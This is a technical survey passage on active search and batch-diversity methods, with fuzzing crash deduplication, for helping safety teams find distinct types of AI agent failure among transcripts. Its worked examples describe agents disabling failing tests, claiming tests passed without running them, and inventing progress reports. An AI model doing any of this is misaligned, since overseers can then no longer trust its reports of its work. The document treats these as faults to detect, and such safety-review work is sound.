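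In practice, an incorrect model is probably the greater danger. Jiang and colleagues warn that lookahead may do harm if the model is wrong, because it plans many steps ahead from false probabilities. Lookahead also assigns little value to checking a missed cluster, for the same reason greedy search does.

### When exploration pays

Lookahead explores early and exploits late, but *FunnelAL* (Rostami and Goodwin, 2026) does the reverse. It starts with one positive and one negative image and checks only likely positives until the share of positives in recent batches falls below a threshold. After that, 40% of each batch consists of images on which a committee of models disagrees. On three benchmarks of birds, aircraft and land use, exploring from the first rounds slowed discovery.

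A version that never explored did about as well on those benchmarks. On a collection of more than two million nature photographs, it found positives slightly faster, but the version that explored trained a better classifier. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) similarly shows theoretically that in some problems one label is enough to find a positive, while learning an accurate classifier takes many. But Rostami and Goodwin searched for one class at a time, such as a single species of bird, and counted positives without measuring how varied the positives were. Their results are therefore weak evidence against exploring when the goal is to find separate types of AI failure.

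One clear advantage of starting late is that a team gives up fewer positives by exploring once the easy ones are gone. The loss is 0.4 of a positive per exploratory label, on average, while the team could still be labelling near A, and it falls to almost nothing once A's neighbourhood is exhausted. A team with 100 labels never reaches that point in the three-cluster pool.

Random exploration would not help that team if the only goal were to find as many positives as possible. A draw outside A has about a 0.4% chance of success. Even if a success revealed 30 neighbours with a 90% chance each, compared with 40% near A, the expected gain would be 0.004 × 30 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.06 positives. With these numbers, efficient nonmyopic search would stay near A for all 100 labels, as greedy search does. For the find alone to justify a random draw, the first positive from a new cluster would have to be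 worth about 100 more positives from A.

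## Giving less credit for each repeated find

A search that only counts positives gives the hundredth variant of a failure as much credit as the first find of a new type. That doesn't suit a team that wants to repair faults. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) notes that a drug search can similarly miss active compounds with quite different structures if it stays in one productive chemical series. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, whose scoring gave full credit for repeats, acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

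One remedy is to change what the search tries to maximise. Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, sort the positives into types and add up a separate reward for each type:

u = Σ f(m_c)

Here m_c is the number of positives of type *c* found so far, and f is a function that rises by less with each find. They usually use log(1 + m), with natural logarithms. In the earlier example of two searches that each found 40 positives, the narrow search, which found only one type, scores log 41 = 3.7, while the broad search, which found 16, 10, 9 and 5 of four types, scores 9.3.

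*ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes a method for finding the failures of language models, suggests a cap instead, with each type earning full credit up to a fixed number of examples and nothing after that. The table compares four rules, scaled so that a first find always earns 1. The last column shows how likely a first find in B would have to be to be worth as much as a 40% chance of a 41st find in A.

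| Rule | 2nd find | 10th find | 41st find | Equally good chance in B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Count positives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Square root, √m | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 3.1% |
| Logarithm, log(1 + m) | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 1.4% |
| Cap of five | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With logarithmic credit, another try near A is worth 0.4 × (log 42 − log 41) = 0.0096. A first find in B is worth log 2 = 0.69, so a try in B with a 1.4% chance of success is worth as much as another try near A.

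### Why the search still stays near A

A random transcript outside A's neighbourhood has only a 0.4% chance of being positive, well below 1.4%. A search that looks one step ahead and uses the logarithm will therefore stay near A. It would leave only after about 141 finds there, but A has only 60 positives. The new reward makes a find in B more valuable but doesn't help locate one, so it can't replace exploration.

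A cap does make the search look beyond A. With a cap of five, it would stop checking near A after about 12 labels and use the other 88 on more or less random transcripts. It would then have about a 30% chance of finding anything in B or C, but would miss about 35 positives it would otherwise have found in A.

Looking further ahead changes the calculation. Suppose the team has all 100 labels left, and a first find in B or C would reveal a neighbourhood as rich as A's. Staying near A throughout gives a final score of log 41. Using one label elsewhere reduces this to log 40.6, a loss of 0.0098. If that label hits a positive, the search can divide the other 99 between two neighbourhoods, which raises its final score by about 2.41. The expected gain is 0.4% × 2.41, or about 0.01, which is roughly equal to the loss.

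So exploration just about breaks even, although in practice C is too small to be worth that much. When the reward only counted positives, exploration was nowhere near breaking even.

### Planning the rest of the budget

Nguyen and Garnett combine the new reward with lookahead in a method they call *diversity-aware active search*. It extends the efficient nonmyopic search described earlier. In the three-cluster pool, each transcript has four possible labels: negative, A, B or C. To choose the next transcript, the program does the following:

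1. It takes a candidate, assumes one of the four labels for it and updates the model.
2. It builds a batch large enough to use up all the remaining labels, adding one transcript at a time and always choosing the one that raises the batch's score most.
3. It repeats this for the other three labels and averages the four scores, weighted by the probability of each label.
4. After scoring every candidate this way, it sends the one with the highest average to the expert. Once the real verdict arrives, it discards the planned batches and starts again.

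Scoring a batch is the difficult part. Ninety transcripts with four possible labels each have 4⁹⁰ combinations of labels, a number with 55 digits. The program avoids this by adding up the probabilities for each type and applying f to the total:

score = Σ f(m_c + sum of the batch's probabilities for type *c*)

This is an upper bound on the true expected reward. By *Jensen's inequality*, the average of a function that levels off is never greater than the function of the average. Suppose B has no finds yet, and a batch contains two transcripts that each have an independent 50% chance of being a find in B. The true expected reward is 0.5 × log 2 + 0.25 × log 3 = 0.62, and the bound is log 2 = 0.69.

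In a test on research papers, the bound had a typical error of only 0.006 for batches of 300. Computing the bound took 0.0004 seconds, while a simulation with about 33,000 samples took more than 14 seconds. But the program already had 50 labelled examples of each type, and the logarithm is nearly straight at that point.

The bound is much looser for a cluster that nobody has found. If there is a 10% chance that 20 transcripts are all in B and a 90% chance that none are, the true expected reward is 0.1 × log 21 = 0.30, while the bound is log 3 = 1.10.

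### What the 63% guarantee covers

Building the batch one item at a time is a greedy shortcut, but the score is *submodular*, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding an item to a set raises the score at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. If adding an item also never lowers the score, the greedy batch is guaranteed to gain at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best batch of that size would gain.

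To see why, suppose the batch will have ten items. At any point, adding all ten items of the best batch would close the remaining gap to the best score. Because returns diminish, the items' separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one item would close a tenth of it or more, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After ten steps, at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original gap remains. For larger batches this limit rises towards 1/e, about 37%. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, trace this theorem to 1978 and note that if P ≠ NP, a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can guarantee more in general.

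They also extend the guarantee to some searches in which each choice depends on earlier results, provided the expected gain from an item never rises as results come in. This condition holds when an engineer places sensors one by one and each may fail independently, since one sensor's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail.

Searching for clusters breaks this condition. Before the first find in B, checking one of B's transcripts has an expected value of about 0.002, because the model assigns only a 0.3% chance that the transcript belongs to B. If one find in B raises that chance to 40%, the value rises to 0.4 × (log 3 − log 2) = 0.16, about 77 times as much. The 63% guarantee therefore covers each planned batch under the approximate score, but not the search as a whole. Nguyen and Garnett prove that the earlier theorem ruling out fast, near-optimal searches still holds when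 rewards diminish.

### The price of balance in drug discovery

In a drug-discovery test, Nguyen and Garnett combined 100,000 ordinary compounds with small groups of active compounds, each group active against a different protein. Each group made up about 0.2% of the pool. Every search started from one active compound and was allowed 500 labels. They ran similar searches for computer science papers, where the types were nine journals and conferences. Papers from these nine made up 31% of the pool.

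The table gives averages over 20 runs with nine types. "Equal share" is the number of finds per type that would have earned the same logarithmic reward if the search had found every type equally often.

| What the lookahead search maximised | Compounds found | Equal share | Papers found | Equal share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of positives | 415 | 3.6 | 459 | 36 |
| Square-root reward | 304 | 9.4 | 448 | 46 |
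| Logarithmic reward | 269 | 12.4 | 434 | 45 |

The logarithmic reward reduced the number of active compounds found by 35%, but the number of papers found by only 6%. Balancing the types probably had a smaller effect on the number of papers because every type of paper was fairly common.

Looking ahead also mattered. A one-step search with the logarithmic reward reached an equal share of 7.3 on the compounds. The best method that gave each type a turn reached 7.5, even though Nguyen and Garnett chose its exploration setting after seeing the results. Diversity-aware search scored lower than the one-step search early on, while it was exploring, but overtook it later.

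It had the highest average score in six of the eight main tests and was not significantly worse than the best in the other two. The exact shape of the reward seems to matter less than whether it levels off. With 14 drug types, the search that maximised the square-root reward did better even on the logarithmic score, though that difference may be due to chance.

The test closest to the situation of a team with 100 labels was a search for *photoswitches*, molecules that change their properties when light hits them. Diversity-aware search scored the equivalent of one find in each of 20 chemical groups. The search that counted positives scored the equivalent of seven groups, and an older method by He and Carbonell, which aims only to find one example of each type, scored 18. But 36% of the molecules in this test were positive, so first finds were far easier than in a pool of rare failures.

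### Types that nobody has named

Diversity-aware search needs to know how many types there are and how likely each item is to belong to each type. Nguyen and Garnett acknowledge that many real searches can't meet this condition. In the nine-type drug test, the program started with no examples of eight types, but it already had those types on its list and gave every compound a 0.1% chance of belonging to each. A safety team can add a type to its list when a reviewer finds one, which helps the search find more cases of that type but doesn't help it find the first.

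However, the program doesn't need a description of a type it hasn't found, because until the first find a type is only an empty slot with a small probability. So a team could reserve a slot for "other" failures if it had a sensible way to set the probability.

Haines and Xiang (2014), in *Active Rare Class Discovery and Classification using Dirichlet Processes*, offer one. After *n* labels, n_c of them in class *c*, their program gives each possibility a weight:

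known class *c*: n_c / (n + α) × how common such items are in class *c*

new class: α / (n + α) × how common such items are in the whole pool

The program then scales the weights to add up to 1. It estimates α from the number of classes found so far. With 100 labels and α = 1, an item that fits the known classes as well as it fits the pool has about a 1% chance of belonging to a new class. If it fits the known classes only a tenth as well as it fits the pool, the chance is about 9%.

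Haines and Xiang tested this on 13 datasets, and it found new classes faster than random sampling on all of them. On network intrusion records with 15 classes, the number of classes found, averaged over a run of 200 labels, was 12.7 for their method and 7.5 for random sampling. But they wanted an accurate classifier, not only to find new classes, and a simpler rule that picked the items least like known classes found new ones faster on eight datasets. As with the unfamiliarity bonus described earlier, many of the new classes in a pool of transcripts would probably be harmless.

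*Active Data Discovery* (Kothawade and Ghosh, 2022) also uses selection rules with diminishing returns, and reports gains of about 10–15% in image recognition on classes missing from the seeds.

#### Clusters in place of types

Another option is to have a program group the pool into provisional clusters and treat each cluster as a type. The reward then depends on how well the clusters match the real types. If the program splits 40 variants of one failure into four clusters of ten, the reward is 4 × log 11 = 9.6, the same as for ten finds from each of four real failure types.

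Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, look for mistakes that an image or text classifier makes with high confidence. They use clusters more cautiously, only to help estimate where mistakes are likely, and base the reward on similarity instead. A mistake earns credit for the items it resembles, unless an earlier find resembles them as closely.

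An earlier method that counted mistakes kept returning similar photographs, mostly of tabby cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld's method scored 24–46% higher on the new reward across four datasets, but the comparison favours it because it was designed to maximise that reward and the earlier method was not. Bansal and Weld also didn't count how many separate causes the mistakes had.

#### Counting distinct finds by similarity

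Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, measure diversity with the *Vendi score*, which does not require sorting finds into types or clusters. The score compares every pair of finds and gives an effective number of distinct ones. It is 1 if all the finds are identical, and equals the number of finds if they have nothing in common. The table shows results for photoswitches and metal alloys, averaged over ten runs.

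| Search | Photoswitches found | Effective number | Alloys found | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 72 | 31 | 7 | 7 |
| Counts positives | 168 | 21 | 186 | 26 |
| Mild preference for variety | 140 | 32 | 174 | 76 |
| Standard Vendi score | 43 | 35 | 154 | 134 |

On the alloys, the standard score made the finds about five times as varied and reduced their number by only 17%. On the photoswitches, searching with it found fewer positives than random sampling.

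The score can fall when a search finds more of the same, whereas the logarithmic reward never falls. If positives within a cluster are identical and the clusters have nothing in common, one find each from A and B scores 2, while 40 from A and one from B score 1.12. A team that wants extra examples to diagnose a fault would do better with the logarithmic reward.

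## Choosing a batch whose members differ

Diminishing credit works best if each case is labeled before the next is chosen. Often, though, the program has to pick a whole batch before it has any of the batch's labels, because several reviewers are working at once or the model is slow to retrain. If one user's agent ran the same job on 50 nights, those 50 sessions will have almost the same score, and a batch of the top 50 can consist entirely of near-copies.

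Suppose a pool contains many groups of 50 near-copies, and each group has a 40% chance of being all positive and is otherwise all negative. A batch of 50 items from one group contains either 50 positives or none, for an average of 20. A team that labelled 50 items one at a time could leave a negative group after a single label. It would use about 1.5 labels on average before reaching a positive group, and would find about 48 positives. A batch with one item from each of 50 groups also finds 20 positives on average, but they come from about 20 different positive groups, which the team can explore in the next round.

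Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested image classifiers that learned from large batches. One selection rule had the unfair advantage of using all the true labels to favour images on which the current model was most wrong, but random selection still produced better classifiers. In a map of one batch of 1,000 images, the rule left large parts of the collection untouched, and Sener and Savarese attribute this to the similarity of the images it chose.

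When Coleman and colleagues searched 10 billion images, choosing the most likely positives to check produced a poor classifier, although the same rule had worked well on smaller collections. They suspect that many of the top-ranked images were near-duplicates.

Where retraining is quick, the simplest remedy is a smaller batch. In Coleman and colleagues' search of 639,906 images, training the classifier took about 0.6 seconds in total for 2,000 labels. In *Learning Rare Category Classifiers on a Tight Labeling Budget*, Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues retrain a simple model after every ten labels and only occasionally update the much slower network that supplies its embeddings. But ten reviewers working at once still need ten items, which can also be near-copies of each other.

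### Maximal marginal relevance

The program can also compare candidates with one another before it fills the batch. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a simple way to do this for search results. Their *maximal marginal relevance* picks one item at a time, each time taking the item with the highest value of

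λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

Setting λ = 1 gives an ordinary relevance ranking, and setting λ = 0 ranks by novelty alone. In rare-case search, the model's score can be used as the relevance score.

Four transcripts with invented scores show how it behaves. In the first, which scores 1, an agent switches off a failing test. The second is a near-copy that also scores 1 and has a similarity of 0.95 to the first. In the third, which scores 0.6, the agent invents a progress report. Its similarity to the first two is 0.1. The fourth is a corrupted log that scores 0.05 and resembles none of the others. The program has chosen the first transcript, and the table gives the values for its second choice.

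| Candidate | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Near-copy | **0.42** | −0.37 | −0.76 |
| Invented report | 0.39 | **0.11** | −0.03 |
| Corrupted log | 0.04 | 0.02 | **0.01** |

Carbonell and Goldstein recommend starting with λ at about 0.3 to get an overview, then raising it to about 0.7 to concentrate on the most important part. A team looking for separate failure types would probably want to stay at the lower value for longer. In Carbonell and Goldstein's pilot study, four of five students chose this method over an ordinary ranking for a search task. But the two researchers also say that ordinary ranking suits searches where relevant documents are few or the searcher needs very high recall. A bank that wants to find every fraudulent payment fits that description better than a team looking for distinct faults.

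The method takes little computation. After each pick, the program compares the remaining items with the new pick and keeps each item's highest similarity to any pick so far. Choosing 50 transcripts from 10,000 takes about half a million comparisons.

### Determinantal point processes

Maximal marginal relevance looks only at the nearest item already chosen. A *determinantal point process* scores the batch as a whole. Physicists first used these processes to describe particles that repel one another. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, apply them to choosing sentences for a summary, and make the probability of a set proportional to

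(product of q² for every item in the set) × det(S)

Here q is an item's quality, and S is the table of similarities between the items in the set, with 1s along the diagonal. The *determinant*, det(S), is a single number calculated from that table. It is 1 if the items have nothing in common and 0 if two of them are identical. For a pair of items with similarity *s*, the whole expression is

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

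The first transcript and its near-copy therefore score 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.10. The first transcript and the invented report score 1 × 0.6² × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.36, the highest of the three pairs, even though the invented report has a much lower quality. The first transcript and the corrupted log score only 0.0025.

In geometric terms, each item is an arrow whose length is its quality, and similar items point in similar directions. The score of a pair is the square of the area its two arrows span, so two long arrows that are nearly parallel score low because they span little area.

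Because the formula multiplies quality and variety, an item of almost no quality can't get into the batch by being unusual. Suppose the batch needs a third transcript. Adding the near-copy to the varied pair lowers the score from 0.36 to 0.03, but adding the corrupted log lowers it to 0.0009, so the formula selects the near-copy. Maximal marginal relevance with λ = 0.3 would select the corrupted log.

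The program can draw a set at random with these probabilities, or look for the set with the highest score. Exact random draws take time proportional to the cube of the pool's size, around a trillion steps for 10,000 transcripts. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, meaning no fast method is known, so programs usually add one item at a time. Kulesza and Taskar got better summaries by looking for the highest-scoring set than by drawing at random. In *SIMILAR*, Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues (2021) put the step-by-step version at roughly b³ × n steps for a batch of *b* from a pool of *n*. Choosing 50 transcripts from 10,000 would take about 1.25 billion steps, plus 100 million similarities to calculate beforehand.

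This kind of filter can also remove near-duplicates from the output of a weak model. *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) describes a program that detects human poses in images and tends to return large clusters of nearly identical poses. The filter keeps poses that are well separated. The monograph also describes a version that fixes the number of items in advance, which a team with a set batch size would need.

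### Facility location

Neither method considers how many other items a choice represents. *Facility location* does. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. A batch's score is

sum, over every item *i* in the pool, of the highest similarity between *i* and any item in the batch

The program repeatedly adds the item that raises this sum most. The score has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee described earlier applies. A corrupted log adds little because it represents only itself, and a near-copy adds little because the first copy already represents the same items.

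Each step checks how well each candidate represents the whole pool. Choosing a batch of b from a pool of n therefore takes on the order of b × n² comparisons, or about five billion for a batch of 50 from 10,000. Kothawade and colleagues reduce this number by splitting the pool at random into parts and choosing a share of the batch from each.

Common items dominate the sum, which is a problem for rare-case search. Suppose nothing in the batch yet resembles an ordinary coding session or a positive from cluster B. If the session has a similarity of 0.6 to 500 others, it adds about 300 to the sum. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9 to the other 29 in its cluster, it adds about 27, so the program will choose the ordinary session.

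### Core-sets

A *core-set* is a small subset that can stand in for a whole collection when training a model. Sener and Savarese choose theirs by distance. At each step, the program finds every unlabelled item's distance to the nearest item that is either labelled or already in the batch, and picks the item for which this distance is greatest:

next item = the *x* that maximises min distance(*x*, *y*) over all *y* labelled or chosen

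The greatest distance that remains after the last pick is the *covering radius*. Finding the batch with the smallest radius is also NP-hard, but this simple rule always gives a radius at most twice the smallest.

The argument for the method is a theorem that bounds the gap between a model's average error on the labelled items and its average error on the whole collection. If the model makes no errors on the labelled items, and its loss changes smoothly from one item to the next, the gap is at most a constant times the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the collection grows. The bound doesn't depend on the number of labels, so more labels improve it only if they shrink the radius, which labelling a hundred more near-copies of labelled items would not do.

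With 50,000 images, 10,000 of them already labelled, calculating the distances took 104 seconds and choosing 5,000 more images to label took two seconds. An optional refinement took another four minutes and improved accuracy slightly. On three image collections, the refined method beat every other rule in the comparison, including random selection and uncertainty sampling.

But in those collections, every image belonged to a class that the classifier had to learn. In the example of four transcripts, converting the similarities to ordinary distances puts the near-copy 0.32 from the first transcript, the invented report 1.34 and the corrupted log 1.41. The program would pick the corrupted log because it is farthest from the first transcript and the program ignores scores. Sener and Savarese recognise this weakness, and their refinement can leave about one image in 10,000 uncovered, but a pool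 of transcripts may well contain a higher proportion of oddities.

### What changes when positives are rare

Covering the pool evenly is a poor way to find something that makes up 0.1% of it. Coleman and colleagues found that the core-set rule never beat random sampling on their rare concepts, and Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech experiment had a similar result.

Adding uncertainty to representativeness didn't help much either. Coleman and colleagues tested *information density*, which multiplies an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. It found 50.8% of the positives, fewer than using uncertainty alone or checking the most likely positives. A run also took about 78 minutes, compared with 45 seconds or less for the others.

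So the objective has to include relevance. *PaDGAN* (2020), a paper on generating engineering designs automatically, describes how a program keeps choosing similar good items if the objective has no term for variety, and concentrates on poor outliers if it has no term for quality.

A common compromise is to keep the few hundred top-scoring items and choose a varied batch from those. In the three-cluster pool, this removes near-copies but can't find B or C. If the team keeps the top 150, all of them lie near A, so the batch varies only within that neighbourhood.

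A determinantal point process has almost the same problem if it uses the model's probabilities directly as quality. The process squares quality, so the hundredfold difference in probability between transcripts near A and those elsewhere becomes a factor of 10,000. The program would fill the second place in the batch with another transcript near A unless its similarity to the first was above 0.9999. If the team used the fourth root of each probability instead, a similarity of 0.95 would be enough to make the program pick a transcript from elsewhere. Most of the transcripts it then picked would be ordinary negatives, so the team would lose as many positives as it does with the random checks discussed earlier.

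### Using known positives to guide the batch

Kothawade and colleagues built a family of selection rules around a short list of known positives. Their fastest rule scores a batch by adding two sums:

- for each known positive, its similarity to the nearest item in the batch
- for each item in the batch, its similarity to the nearest known positive

The first sum keeps the batch varied, because a batch that clusters around one known positive scores badly on the others, and the second sum keeps it relevant. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the pool. With ten known positives, choosing 50 transcripts from 10,000 takes about five million steps.

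They tested these rules on three image collections in which they had made some classes scarce. The best of them produced classifiers whose accuracy on the scarce classes was about 10–18% higher than with earlier methods, including uncertainty sampling and core-sets. A rule that considered only relevance did worse, as did one that added a separate term for variety to relevance. The second result is some evidence against formulas like maximal marginal relevance.

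These results are weak evidence about how well the method would find a missed cluster. The scarce classes together made up about 5–17% of the pool, and the list of known examples covered all of them, so the program never had to discover a class. Most of the competing methods also didn't use that list when choosing images. If a safety team's known positives all came from cluster A, both sums would favor transcripts that resemble A.

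In another experiment, more relevant to near-copies, they duplicated a fifth of the pool ten times over. They then compared methods that vary only the current batch with methods that also avoid images resembling earlier batches. The second group chose more distinct images and finished about 3–5% ahead in accuracy. A team can get some of this benefit with any of the four methods by treating everything already labelled as part of the batch.

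Ideally, a team could ask for items that are similar to its known positives but not too similar. A rule from Kothawade and colleagues takes a list of items to approach and a list to avoid. Each pool item counts only to the extent that it is closer to the first list than to the second. If the team puts its known positives on both lists, the two similarities cancel and every batch scores zero.

Their solution is to sharpen the similarities to the second list so that only very close matches count. For example, raising them to the tenth power turns 0.95 into 0.60 but 0.6 into 0.006. A near-copy of a known failure can then contribute at most 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, while a looser relative can contribute up to 0.59. An item with a similarity of 0.1 can contribute no more than 0.1, so the rule favours relatives of known failures over unrelated items.

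### Searching only near labelled items

Even simple selection rules are slow on large pools. *SEALS*, the neighbour-only search by Coleman and colleagues mentioned earlier, adds each newly chosen item's neighbours to the list of candidates. On the collection of 639,906 images, with 100 neighbours per labelled item, it examined 6% of the pool and found 74.2% of the positives, almost the same share as the full search. The time per run fell from 43 seconds to 12.

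Such a search could easily get stuck around its seeds, but it also follows the neighbours of negatives, and the 95 random negatives among its starting labels gave it candidates in many parts of the pool. In a pool of 10,000 transcripts, 100 labelled items with 100 neighbours each could reach most of the pool, so restricting candidates to neighbours would hardly matter. A search that started only from positives would be much more confined.

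Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, argue that SEALS still explores too little, because each round's new candidates are few compared with those it already had. Their method starts a fresh list every round:

1. From the labelled items of each class, it picks ten *anchors* that lie far apart.
2. It retrieves the 50 nearest unlabelled neighbours of each anchor.
3. It keeps at most about 1,000 of these and applies an ordinary selection rule to them.

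They tested it on four text-classification tasks. The table shows results for uncertainty sampling with BERT, a language model from 2018, after equal numbers of labels. The scores summarise F1 on the rare classes over the whole run, so they are comparable only within a row. The last column shows a method that draws 10,000 random items from the pool each round and applies uncertainty sampling to those.

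| Task | Share of each rare class | AnchorAL | SEALS | Random subset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agriculture products | 0.09% | 64.9 | 63.7 | 54.3 |
| Four product categories | 0.09–0.78% | 65.3 | 67.8 | 65.0 |
| Toxic comments | 1% | 99.0 | 97.6 | 94.6 |
| Business news | 1% | 118.2 | 120.8 | 118.0 |

AnchorAL took 3–8 minutes per run to choose items, compared with 61–85 for SEALS. Its advantage in accuracy is less clear, since it was slightly ahead of SEALS on two tasks and slightly behind on the other two. On the four product categories, results varied too much between runs for the differences to mean much. The random subset did about as well as AnchorAL on two tasks.

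The random subset failed when it was too small. In a separate test on the agriculture task, AnchorAL scored 73.5, but a version that took a similar number of candidates at random scored 33.6. At a prevalence of 0.09%, 1,000 random items contain about one positive and 10,000 contain about nine.

Lesci and Vlachos report that AnchorAL found more rare items than the other methods, averaged over three selection rules. Their comparison counts items, not clusters, although they present the result as discovering new clusters. They suspect that exploring may have hurt results on the business news, because the rare items there may have been close to the ones already known.

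All these methods need at least one positive. Brangbour, Bruneau and colleagues (2022), in *Cold Start Active Learning Strategies in the Context of Imbalanced Classification*, start without any. They searched a pool of 10,000 tweets for the 6% or so that were about a hurricane's floods. Their program divides the pool into clusters, ranks the clusters, and takes a few tweets from each of the highest-ranked. This guarantees variety with very little effort. However, the initial ranking gives low scores to clusters that are small, compact and far from the rest, and a missed group of failures may be exactly that kind of cluster.

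### Variety in wording and variety in failures

Every method here depends on its measure of similarity. Kothawade and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and Sener and Savarese found that their method did much better when the model had learned better features. For AI failures, the usual measure is distance between embeddings, but embeddings of whole transcripts largely reflect subject, language and style.

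Suppose a team already has a transcript in which an agent switched off a failing test in a web shop's code and then wrote that all tests passed. In a second transcript, an agent did the same in a physics simulation, working in Russian. In a third, an agent working on the same web shop wrote that all tests passed but had never run them. The second might have a similarity of 0.3 to the first, and the third a similarity of 0.95. If the second and third are of equal quality, a determinantal point process scores the second at 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and the third at 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10. It would fill the batch with the second, a variant of the known failure, and leave out the third, which is a new type.

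Both mistakes waste labels, but the second is harder to notice. Reviewers who keep seeing the same fault in different settings will eventually realise that the batches are less varied than they look, but they won't see a new fault that the program rejected as a repeat. A model that writes its own attacks can also exploit the first mistake by rewording one attack to collect a reward for variety.

Better embeddings may help. Mullapudi and colleagues update theirs as labels arrive, so that distances reflect the class they are looking for. This would probably help separate a known failure from harmless transcripts, but the labels contain no information about types of failure that nobody has found. Another option is to have a language model describe in one sentence what went wrong in each suspicious transcript, and to compare those sentences. The descriptions leave out much of the subject matter,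 but this works only if the model detects the fault.

A team can test any of these measures on failures it already understands. An expert looks at perhaps 50 pairs of failures and decides for each pair whether one repair would fix both. If failures that share a cause are no closer together by the measure than failures that don't, a batch that looks varied by that measure may contain only one type of failure.

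## Fuzzing: seeking new program paths and merging duplicate crashes

Software engineers also ask whether one repair would fix two failures, and they have answered this question for tens of thousands of crashes at a time. The crashes come from *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones crash it. For example, an image viewer might receive a million slightly damaged image files. A crash usually means the program has a bug, and some of these bugs would let an attacker take control of a computer.

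A *fuzzer*, the tool that generates the inputs, can check each one without an expert, because a crash is easy to detect automatically. Experts spend their time working out which crashes are new.

### How coverage guides the search

Most modern fuzzers use the same loop, which Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out in general form. In a coverage-guided fuzzer such as AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), it works like this:

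1. Put a few seed inputs in a queue.
2. Pick an input from the queue and change it at random, for example by replacing some of its characters.
3. Run the program on the changed input. Record whether it crashes and which *transitions* it makes, meaning steps from one block of code directly to another.
4. If the run made a transition that no earlier run had made, add the changed input to the queue.
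5. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

The fuzzer can therefore add an input to the queue even if it doesn't cause a crash. Suppose a program crashes only on the four-character input "BUG!", and checks the characters one at a time. With 256 possible values for each character, a random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of causing the crash. But when the first character is right, the program goes on to check the second, which is a new transition, so the fuzzer stores that input and makes further changes to it. If each change replaces one of the four characters at random, and the fuzzer always works from the input that got furthest, each correct character takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average, and finding the crash takes about 4,100.

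A greedy search would have nothing to learn from here, because the first three correct characters produce no positives.

The fuzzer's results still depend heavily on its seeds. Klees and colleagues found that AFLFast, a variant of AFL, produced more than 1,000 crashes in the program nm when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small non-empty one.

### Two ways to recognise a duplicate

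Fuzzers usually sort crashes with one of two automatic rules. AFL uses the *coverage profile*, counting a crash as unique if the run made a transition that no earlier crash had made, or skipped one that every earlier crash had made. Suppose a program contains a function that always crashes, and calls it from one place if the input starts with "a" and from another if it doesn't. The program has one bug, but AFL counts two unique crashes because the two routes use different transitions.

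The other rule uses the *call stack*, the list of functions in progress when the program crashes. A *stack hash* turns the most recent entries, often three to five, into a short code, and crashes with the same code count as duplicates. The table adapts an example from Klees and colleagues. The functions "format" and "trim" each have a bug that damages a piece of text, and the program crashes later, when "output" tries to use the text.

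| Crash | Call stack, most recent function first | Location of the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | output, prepare, format, load | format |
| 2 | output, prepare, format, import | format |
| 3 | output, prepare, trim, load | trim |

Hashing the top three functions correctly gives two bugs. Hashing the top four gives three, because it separates the first two crashes, and hashing the top two gives only one, because it misses the bug in "trim". The right number of functions might differ for another program, and nobody knows it in advance.

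### Nine bugs behind 57,000 crashes

Klees and colleagues measured how accurate these rules were. They fuzzed cxxfilt, a small programmers' tool, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule counted as unique. Programmers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions of the program from its later history and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they attributed the crash to the bug that the change had fixed.

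A change can also stop a crash by accident, for instance by rearranging memory. To guard against this, the researchers compiled each version with extra checks that report many memory errors even if the program keeps running. They also read each relevant change to make sure it fixed only one bug, and split one large change into five.

Nine bugs accounted for 57,044 of the "unique" crashes. Stack hashing came closer to the true count but still produced 595 hashes for the nine bugs, about 66 per bug.

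| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes also produced by other crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three bugs account for 98% of the crashes. An engineer who examined 100 random crashes would have had about a 1.7% chance of seeing bug I and a 0.35% chance of seeing bug G. Keeping one crash per stack hash would have preserved bug I, but it could easily have discarded bug G, because crashes from other bugs also produced both of its hashes.

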